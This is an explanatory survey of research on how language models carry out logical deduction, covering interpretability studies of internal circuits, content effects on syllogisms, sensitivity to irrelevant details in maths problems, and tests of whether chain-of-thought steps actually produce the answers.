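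*Comprehension Without Competence* goes further and argues that transformers lack the architecture for principled reasoning. This claim is harder to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' network, a transformer that learned a general rule for its task. The paper replies that such findings may reflect how a particular network was trained rather than principles that apply to networks in general. The variety of methods that Zhong and colleagues found gives this some support. But if training determines whether a network learns a rule, a model's failure to apply one is not enough to show that its architecture is the cause.

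## How does a network carry out a deduction internally?

To solve the bridge problem in a single forward pass, a network has to find the rule about the bridge, check whether its conditions hold, and move the result to the last position in the text by the final layer. Researchers have traced parts of this process in several language models. Early, middle and late layers handle different parts of a problem, in a fairly consistent order. Researchers know much more about where the information goes than about how the network applies an operation such as "or" to it.

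### Eleven rules in four models

In January 2026, Danchun Chen, Qiyao Yan and colleagues published *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which covers 11 rules of propositional logic. These include double negation ("not not A" is the same as A) and De Morgan's law ("not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B"). The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3, along with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately, without a chain of thought.

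A one-hop problem gives the values of some letters and asks about an expression that contains them. A two-hop problem adds an intermediate letter. For example, A is true, B is false, C is "A and B", D is true, and the question is whether "C or D" is true. A model could answer correctly without working out C, because D alone makes "C or D" true. This may be one reason Qwen3-8B did about as well on two-hop problems (88%) as on one-hop problems (86%) when the facts came first.

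Each problem has a clean version and a corrupted version. The corrupted version usually changes the facts so that the opposite answer is correct. There are 20,000 pairs, and each appears once with the facts first and once with the expression first.

| Model | Facts first: clean version right | Facts first: both versions right | Expression first: clean version right | Expression first: both versions right |
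|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would get about 50% of the clean problems and 25% of the pairs right, so Llama and Mistral were not far above chance. Putting the expression first lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by about 13 percentage points, although the order doesn't affect the logic.

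Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs that a model got right in both versions. Activation patching works best on these pairs because the two runs clearly lead to opposite answers. But when the facts come first, this selection excludes about a quarter of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and nearly two-thirds for Mistral. The models' errors could come from the same process going slightly wrong or from a different process.

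### One problem, layer by layer

In one of the problems, A is true, B is false, and C = (not A or not B). "Not A" is false, but "not B" is true, so C is true. In the corrupted version, B is also true, so both halves of the expression are false and C is false.

Chen and colleagues first tested which parts of a prompt the model needs at which depth. One layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output for the facts, the expression or the query ("C is") with an average over the whole prompt, which erases most of what the layer added there. Erasing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers. They call this staged computation. The stages overlap, and a few early layers mattered for every part of the prompt, so the order of the stages is more meaningful than their exact boundaries.

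When the expression came before the facts in the prompt, the facts still mattered earliest, followed by the expression and then the query. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the layers work through the prompt from left to right.

The researchers then followed the information from token to token by activation patching, one token and one layer at a time. They measured how far each clean vector moved the corrupted run back towards the clean version's answer. With the facts first, the most influential positions in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, were:

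| Layers | Where the copied vector had most effect | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | The truth value in a fact | "False" in "B is False" |
| 14–23 | The end of the expression | The end of "(not A or not B)" |
| 24–35 | The end of the query | "is" in "C is" |

Restoring most other tokens had almost no effect. In the first layers, only the token "False" carries the information that B is false, so restoring that token is enough to change the answer. By the middle layers, the end of the expression has picked up the wrong value, and restoring the original token has less effect. The paper calls this movement information transmission.

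Patching shows that the information that decides the answer passes through these positions at roughly these depths, but not what form it takes. The two versions differ in the values of both B and C, so the vector at the end of the expression might carry "B is false", "not B is true" or "C is true". Restoring any of these could restore the answer, but only "C is true" would mean that the model had already evaluated the expression. The prompts with the expression first can't distinguish these possibilities. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the expression's tokens contain no information about facts stated later.

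### Returning to the facts

In forward chaining, a fact stays in the collection and any later step can use it. The models also return to the facts after first reading them, which Chen and colleagues call fact retrospection. In the middle layers, influence shifts from the truth values to the tokens that name the variables, as if the model were looking up the value of each letter. This pattern was clear only in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral, although the paper describes it as universal across its models.

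The truth values also kept some influence in the late layers, especially on harder problems. The correlation between difficulty and this late influence averaged about 0.45 across combinations of rule and number of hops. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model retains the original facts when it cannot fully combine them into an answer earlier. The correlation fits this explanation, but they did not test whether the late influence helps the model solve hard problems.

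The fourth mechanism is a division of labour between attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, 66 "splitting" heads attend mainly to the commas between parts of the problem, 129 "transmission" heads gather information within a part and send it to the end, and 175 "fact-retrieval" heads attend to the words "True" and "False". To test these heads, the researchers removed some of them by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing the 64 most important transmission heads from Qwen3-14B reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 57.4%, and removing 64 splitting heads reduced it to 75.2%. Removing random heads from outside the three groups did not reduce accuracy.

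The results were less clear in the other models. In Llama, accuracy fell to about 55% whichever group the researchers removed, and in Mistral, removing random heads also seriously hurt performance. The classification may also make the groups look more distinct than they are. The researchers selected heads that affected the answer, then gave each the label that best fitted its attention pattern, so every selected head received one of the three roles.

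These experiments don't show how the network performs the logical operation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell when the feed-forward networks matter, but not whether those networks store the facts, evaluate "or" and "not", or do something else.

### Starting from the question

Earlier work on implication comes closer to identifying the individual steps. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models problems such as this one:

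- Two rules: C follows if either A or B holds, and E follows if D holds.
- Three facts: A and D are true, while B is false.
- The question is whether C is true.

After seeing a few worked examples, the models replied with a short proof. For this problem, the proof should begin "A is true". To write even the first letter, the model has to find the rule about C, look up A and B, and choose the one that makes the rule apply. The researchers studied the network just before it wrote that letter.

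Researchers found four groups of attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B that act one after another. The first group finds the relevant rule. One of its heads places over 85% of its attention, on average, on the conclusion of the rule that the question asks about. The second group moves this information to the position where the answer will begin. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth picks out the letter to write.

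To test whether these 13 heads were sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran the model on a question about C but fixed every other attention head at the output it had when the question was about E. The model kept 94% of its normal preference for the right answer to the question about C. When they also fixed the rule-finding heads, the preference almost completely reversed, towards the answer to the question about E. Fixing any of the other three groups instead removed most or all of the preference.

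This is strong evidence that the 13 heads are enough to switch the model from one question to the other. The test would not detect a component that does the same thing for both questions, even if the model needed it to reason. That may be why Hong and colleagues found only a small role for most feed-forward networks. Their task also depends heavily on finding the right rule and fact, which is what attention does best, while Chen and colleagues' problems require the model to evaluate an expression.

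Hong and colleagues call the process "lazy" because the model does little of it before reaching the question. This makes the model more like Prolog, which works backward from a query, than the forward-chaining program, which derives everything it can. The larger Gemma-2-27B had the same four groups but did more of the work in parallel. It also had heads that attended to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affected the answer. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's answer depends on the logical operator.

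Small three-layer networks trained only on this task were almost always right, compared with about 83% for Gemma-2-9B on the "or" problems. But their steps were mixed together, and they began working out the answer before they reached the question. So a process that people can divide into clear steps is not necessarily more accurate.

### Suppressing the repeated term

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements about categories. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes the conclusion "Therefore, all A are".

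A logician would link A to C through B. GPT-2 instead starts with the wrong answer and corrects it:

1. Early heads recognise that the phrase "A are" has appeared before, followed by B, and make B more probable.
2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 makes the repeated letter less probable.
4. Later heads copy C to the last position, and C overtakes B.

To find these heads, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then restored parts of the original run. Removing the heads in the resulting circuit made the model worse, and removing all the other heads restored the original performance. The circuit still worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each", so it does not depend on one exact wording.

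The circuit does not work for syllogisms in general. Of the 15 forms that are always valid, GPT-2 completed only four correctly at least 60% of the time, and it used the circuit for those four. On the worst form, it was right only 4% of the time. It is also unclear whether the circuit implements a rule of inference at all. A network that suppresses whichever letter appears twice might also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. The other forms that Kim and colleagues tested were all valid.

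GPT-2 is very small by current standards, but this kind of suppression also appeared in some newer models. Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern and got every syllogism with letters right, and two small Qwen2.5 models did the same with suppression at a different position. When real words replaced the letters, other heads that carry world knowledge also affected the result.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

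The prompts so far contain all the facts needed, but a model often has to retrieve facts from its weights. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, it can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could take a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, like the one from the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. Another path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the two-step method and the shortcut at the same time.

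When the researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers changed only the intermediate result, replacing the features for Texas with those for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This goes further than restoring a correct answer, because the intervention produced a new answer that the two-step explanation had predicted. It shows that the model's second step can apply the same operation to a different input state.

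The swap does not measure how much of the original answer came from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut. When the researchers substituted something other than a US state, they sometimes had to make its features much stronger before the answer changed. This suggests the second step works less well outside the category it usually handles.

Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their examples are a biased sample. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It treats the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

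### When the first fact arrives too late

A network may store both facts and still fail to combine them. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the model identifies Texas only after the layers that can look up its capital, it can't use those layers in that pass.

Pan and colleagues describe evidence for this from a 2024 study by Biran and colleagues. When the model answered correctly, early layers identified the intermediate item, such as Texas, and later layers used it to find the answer. Many wrong answers occurred when the model identified it too late. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the rest of the network again. This gives the model more layers in which to use the intermediate result, and it corrected some of the wrong answers.

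Back-patching adds no new facts, so when it corrects an answer, the model already had the knowledge it needed and could combine it if the intermediate result arrived early enough. Late arrival may not explain every failure, however. In other research that Pan and colleagues describe, Llama-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate item but often failed to apply the second fact to it. Another study found that the intermediate item can be so prominent in the later layers that it outweighs the final answer. In the Dallas example, such a model would answer "Texas".

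As a partial remedy, that last study let earlier layers use results from later layers at other positions in the text, which made the model substantially more accurate on two-step questions. Writing "Texas" in a chain of thought has a similar effect.

### Roles and a shared workspace

Replacing Texas with California works because the same operation can apply to more than one state. A logical rule is more general, since P and Q can stand for any statement. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that treat words as variables in this way.

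Suppose a model sees "dog cup dog" and then has to complete "pen hat". The pattern requires "pen", although the two sequences have no words in common. Yang and colleagues reported that models do this in three stages. Attention heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, such as "first item" or "second item". Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that fills it. If the early heads discard the identity of the words, this would be a learned version of the separate roles and fillers that Smolensky built by hand. The evidence comes from short patterns and analogies, so it does not show that models use the same heads in a long deduction.

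In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models have something that functions like the shared workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. A similar workspace in a neural network would let its different parts share intermediate results.

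Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal vector would make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the vector at one position would alter the network's final vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The reading for a vector h is then

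lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the network's final vector into a score for each token. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, for example, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's internal representations lie outside this "J-space". When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. The researchers chose these representations because they can influence what the model writes, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. It is more informative that complex reasoning also depends on them,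 because this suggests that an unspoken result such as "Texas" is stored in a form that many parts of the network can use.

Like a chain of thought, the J-space can contain ideas that do not follow from anything, so its contents cannot be treated as established statements. Suppressing the whole space cannot show which operation a particular deduction needs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens captures the workspace only approximately and that its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

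The Anthropic researchers do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, or take a position on whether it has subjective experience. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned them about the work before publication, and report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response.

### How closely this resembles an algorithm

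The clearest case of a learned deduction algorithm comes from a much smaller transformer, which Pan and colleagues describe, trained to find paths through tree diagrams. It works backward from the goal and climbs one level of the tree in each layer, using some tokens as working memory for other branches. The number of layers limits how far it can climb, so for longer paths it also uses a heuristic that looks one step ahead.

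The evidence from large language models is less complete. The order of the stages and the effects of the interventions are hard to explain if the models only match surface features of a question to a stored answer. But most of the results are averages over many prompts. An attention head can have a large effect on average without doing the same thing every time, so these averages don't show that it applies a rule of inference, which has to work in every case.

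Qwen3-14B solved all of Chen and colleagues' De Morgan problems, which combine "not" with "and" or "or", whether the facts or the expression came first. But it solved only 54% of the problems based on a contradiction when the facts came first, and 48% when the expression came first. A contradiction such as "A and not A" is false whatever the value of A, so a system that had learned general rules for "and" and "not" should do at least as well on these problems. With the facts first, the smaller Qwen3-8B did better on them than Qwen3-14B, solving 64%. Both models seem to have learned procedures that work well for some combinations of operators and poorly for others.

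Knowing how a model solved one problem would be more useful if it helped predict whether the model could solve a variation. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, argue that interpretability research still consists largely of case studies that are difficult to compare and generalise. In the competition they set up, entrants use a model's internal workings to predict whether it would still solve an olympiad mathematics problem it has already solved if details such as the numbers changed. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe of the model's internal activations was right about 58% of the time (±7.5 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its solution was right 69% of the time (±10 points), although confidence reveals little about which procedure the model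 used.

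## Does the form of an argument or its content decide the answer?

In logic, an argument's form alone decides whether it is valid. People also respond to its content, and accept invalid arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion. Language models have the same tendency. The best recent models barely show it on short textbook arguments, but logically irrelevant changes can still alter their answers to other kinds of question.

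### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, sort syllogisms by whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether it is true in the real world. They give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
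| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The argument about roses is invalid, which is easy to miss because its premises and conclusion are true. The argument about mice has the same form but leads from true premises to a false conclusion, which proves the form invalid. The argument about whales is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Its conclusion can be false only because the first premise is false.

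### Content effects in people and early language models

Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted about 90% of invalid syllogisms that had believable conclusions.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models three kinds of logic problem, newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The 625 people in the main experiment each answered only one question of each kind, so they could not practise. The models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, date from 2022 and 2023.

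The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both people and models were usually right, and the content had no significant effect on their accuracy.

Content mattered much more when they had to judge whether a syllogism was valid. People and all the models were more accurate when belief pointed to the right answer. Regression results in the preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), imply the following accuracy for three of the models:

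| Model | Belief supports the right answer | Belief conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

Guessing would score 50%, so PaLM 2-M's 27% means that it usually went with belief when belief and logic disagreed.

The third task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could break it. They do much better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

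Most people in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment did badly even with realistic rules. Among the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, accuracy was about 38% with realistic rules and 16% with arbitrary ones, the score expected from picking two cards at random. The models also did better with realistic rules, and the large ones generally did better than people. People tended to err by picking the cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card that could not break the rule, such as F.

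Scores on this task can be misleading. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that picking the cards a rule mentions sometimes gives the right answer. If the rule is "if a card has a D, it does not have a 3", the cards to check are D and 3, which are also the cards the rule mentions.

### Syllogisms in newer models

Content effects usually shrink when a model writes out its reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on syllogisms about familiar categories such as dogs and labradors. Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, had the following accuracy when it answered immediately and when the prompt asked for a chain of thought:

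| Type of argument | Immediate answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |

The size of the content effect is the average of two gaps, one among the valid arguments and one among the invalid ones. It fell from about 35 percentage points to 10 for this model, and from 21 points to about 1 for Qwen3-14B, whose developers trained it to write long chains of thought.

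Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. To find a "validity" direction, they took the average internal vector for arguments that a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. They found a "plausibility" direction in the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. In the two models they studied most closely, the cosine similarity between these directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, the similarity was between −0.17 and 0.13.

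Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its verdict from invalid to valid. This shows that the overlap between the plausibility and validity directions can cause errors. Models with more overlap also had larger content effects. These results fit the earlier finding that attention heads carrying world knowledge affect how small models complete syllogisms.

A chain of thought can also merely justify a biased answer. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had to reason step by step about an invalid syllogism ending "No birds are cows" and called it a classic example of a valid argument. The paper reports the same kind of failure on many problems where belief and logic conflict.

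Content affects stronger models less. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between problems where logic and belief agreed and problems where they conflicted. Some other models had gaps of 28 to 47 points, but these exaggerate the effect of belief. The researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, and only 24% of the problems had believable conclusions, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have a gap of about 52 points even though content had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap but recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "incorrect".

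### When formal logic and everyday reasoning disagree

Whether an argument's form makes it valid depends on which logic we use. In traditional logic, "some unicorns are hairy" follows from "all unicorns are hairy", because traditional logic assumes that there are unicorns. Modern logic doesn't assume this, so it accepts only 15 of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on 9,600 examples of these 24 forms in English and Chinese. GPT-5 followed modern logic every time, whatever the subject matter. A system that judged only the form would do the same, although the test included no forms that both logics reject. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was less consistent, accepting 63% or 98% of the English arguments depending on whether the subject of the conclusion exists.

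Reinforcement learning seems to push models towards modern logic. On English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic 70% of the time in its ordinary mode and 98% in its reasoning mode. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step had a smaller effect.

Reasoning models can also be more formal than a user wants. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since 2 + 2 is not 5, it follows that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside. Few people would accept that argument. Conversely, most people who are told "you may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake, although this does not follow in standard formal systems.

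Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four open reasoning models on 200 problems, including many of these two kinds. The models were nearly perfect when formal logic and everyday judgement agreed that an argument was valid. When the two disagreed, the models tended to follow formal logic. They accepted almost every argument like the one about the blue car, while ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought often gave the everyday answer. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly. The researchers themselves decided which arguments people would accept, so the study does not measure how often people would agree with the researchers' judgements.

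### Do human-like errors count against reasoning?

Content effects are strong evidence that a model does not work like a theorem prover. If a model accepts the argument about roses and rejects the one about mice, something other than form has affected its answer.

Errors caused by an argument's content are weaker evidence that the model does not reason, because people make them too. Even mathematicians score below 50% on the Wason task, a test of conditional reasoning, when its rules are arbitrary. Lampinen and colleagues argue that critics who cite such errors assume reasoning must be a purely formal operation on symbols. They suggest that abstract reasoning may instead be a matter of degree in both people and models. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen adds that the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, was notorious for flawed attempted proofs. A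 language model recently found a counterexample to it.

This argument works best if models and people make the errors for similar reasons. Lampinen and colleagues say that a model may copy mistakes from text that people wrote, or it may have learned that believable statements are usually true, which is a useful expectation for predicting text and for everyday life. Their experiments cannot distinguish these two explanations. If models merely copy the mistakes, their resemblance to people reveals little about how either reasons.

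Similar scores can also hide different abilities, as Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three each show red 50% of the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then say which button is different.

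Suppose a player presses button A twice and sees red both times. That result is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)² = 3.24 times as likely if A is the unusual button as if it is one of the others. All four buttons were equally likely to be the unusual one at the start, so the probability that it is A is now 3.24 ÷ (3.24 + 3), or about 52%. If a third press shows green, the probability drops to about 18%. Even a player who does these calculations perfectly and chooses the best button to press each time wins only 67.8% of the games.

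The people in the study won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues then separated the losses caused by choosing buttons poorly from the losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions when they reasoned at length, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons. Longer reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced losses from poor button choices by only 3.0 points.

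Prior beliefs can also affect how models respond to new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with conclusions that hold by default but have exceptions, just as penguins are an exception to "birds fly". Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. GPT-5.1's bias score was 0.94 on default rules but 0.25 on simpler problems about inherited properties. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, so the effect may also depend on how much a model writes before it answers.

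### Changing the names and numbers

Arithmetic word problems allow a similar test, because the method of solving them does not depend on details such as people's names. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Harder versions added one or two clauses that required extra steps. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

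| Version | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 questions | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| New names and numbers | 79% | 95% | 93% |
| One extra clause | 68% | 94% | 95% |
| Two extra clauses | 42% | 88% | 94% |
| Irrelevant detail | 22% | 63% | 77% |

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

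Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and found no evidence of formal reasoning. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. On a set of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 4 percentage points above or below that by chance, so modest differences between sets mean little. GPT-4o's score did not fall, and o1-preview's 3-point drop could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemma's 8-point drop, but larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

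The extra clauses raise a different problem, because they add steps as well as words, and each added step is another chance to make a mistake.

The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, and chance cannot explain a fall from 95% to 63%. Leaving out the small kiwis is a failure of exact logic, since nothing in the problem says to exclude them. But people may expect every detail in a school problem to matter, so a reader might reasonably think that the small kiwis should not count. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to say how unusual the models' mistake is.

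The reasoning model o1-preview handled both the extra clauses and the irrelevant details best. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. But later models remained somewhat sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1, for example, produced inconsistent results on reworded GSM8K problems.

### Likely answers and reversed facts

Training teaches a language model which text is likely, and this can affect its answer even when a task has an exact solution. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

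An imperfect decoder that also relies on likelihood would make such errors. Suppose a model's reading of the letters favours an unusual word over a common one by 5 to 1, but the common word is 100 times more likely at that point in the sentence. Together, these make the common word 20 times more probable, so the model will usually write it. An exact decoder rules out every wrong word, so likelihood has no effect.

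Writing out the steps helps but does not remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4's accuracy with a chain of thought ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how likely the answer was. Reinforcement learning made OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, much more accurate, but a follow-up by McCoy and colleagues found that its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was unlikely.

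A model's answer can also depend on the direction in which it learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a person's name followed by a description. The models could give the description when asked about the name, but they usually failed to give the name when asked who fitted the description. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time.

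A logic program that stores "A is B" as an identity can use it in either direction. Training a network to predict B after A does not necessarily make A more likely after B. This failure resembles the lack of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to networks, but it mainly affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights. If "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can usually reverse it. A chain of thought could also help if the model can think of A as a candidate, because it could then check whether A is B, which is the direction it learned.

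## Do the written steps produce the answer?

In a derivation, the conclusion depends on the lines above it. A language model that writes out a chain of thought can still give an answer that doesn't follow from its steps, or write steps that support an answer it would have given anyway.

Written steps can also affect an answer without fully showing what caused it. Suppose a user's remark that a professor favours option B leads a model to write three paragraphs arguing for B and then choose it. The paragraphs may have made B more likely, but they don't mention the professor. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what caused the answer. Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. To measure faithfulness, they also need to know something that caused the answer, such as a hint they added to the prompt.

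### Cutting and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before each answer. In one experiment, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

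In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought, the model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave 24%, so the model had relied on the altered chain of thought.

The results varied greatly between tests. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over every place where the researchers cut or altered the text.

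| Test | Accuracy without written steps | Accuracy with written steps | Answer changed after a cut | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model hardly used its written steps and didn't need them. It relied on them most in algebra, where they also helped most. But a model can depend on steps that hardly help it. On LogiQA, cutting the steps short changed about a quarter of the answers, even though writing them barely improved accuracy.

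Lanham and colleagues also tested two less obvious ways a chain of thought might help. They replaced the words with dots to see whether the model was using the extra tokens for calculations that the words don't describe, and found no improvement. They also paraphrased the text, in case the exact wording carried hidden information, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Newer models have given different results on both tests.

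### Reasoning models repair the damage

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* reports a much larger experiment with nine open reasoning models. The researchers stopped each model at one of five points in a correct solution, made one of seven changes to the text, and had it finish the solution eight times. The changes included adding a false mathematical fact, scrambling a step with random characters, and replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts.

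What the models wrote next suggests that they did not ignore the changes to their text. After the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", pointed out that the passage was irrelevant, and returned to the problem. Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Inserting Wikipedia text more than tripled the average length of the chain of thought, although two models account for much of that increase.

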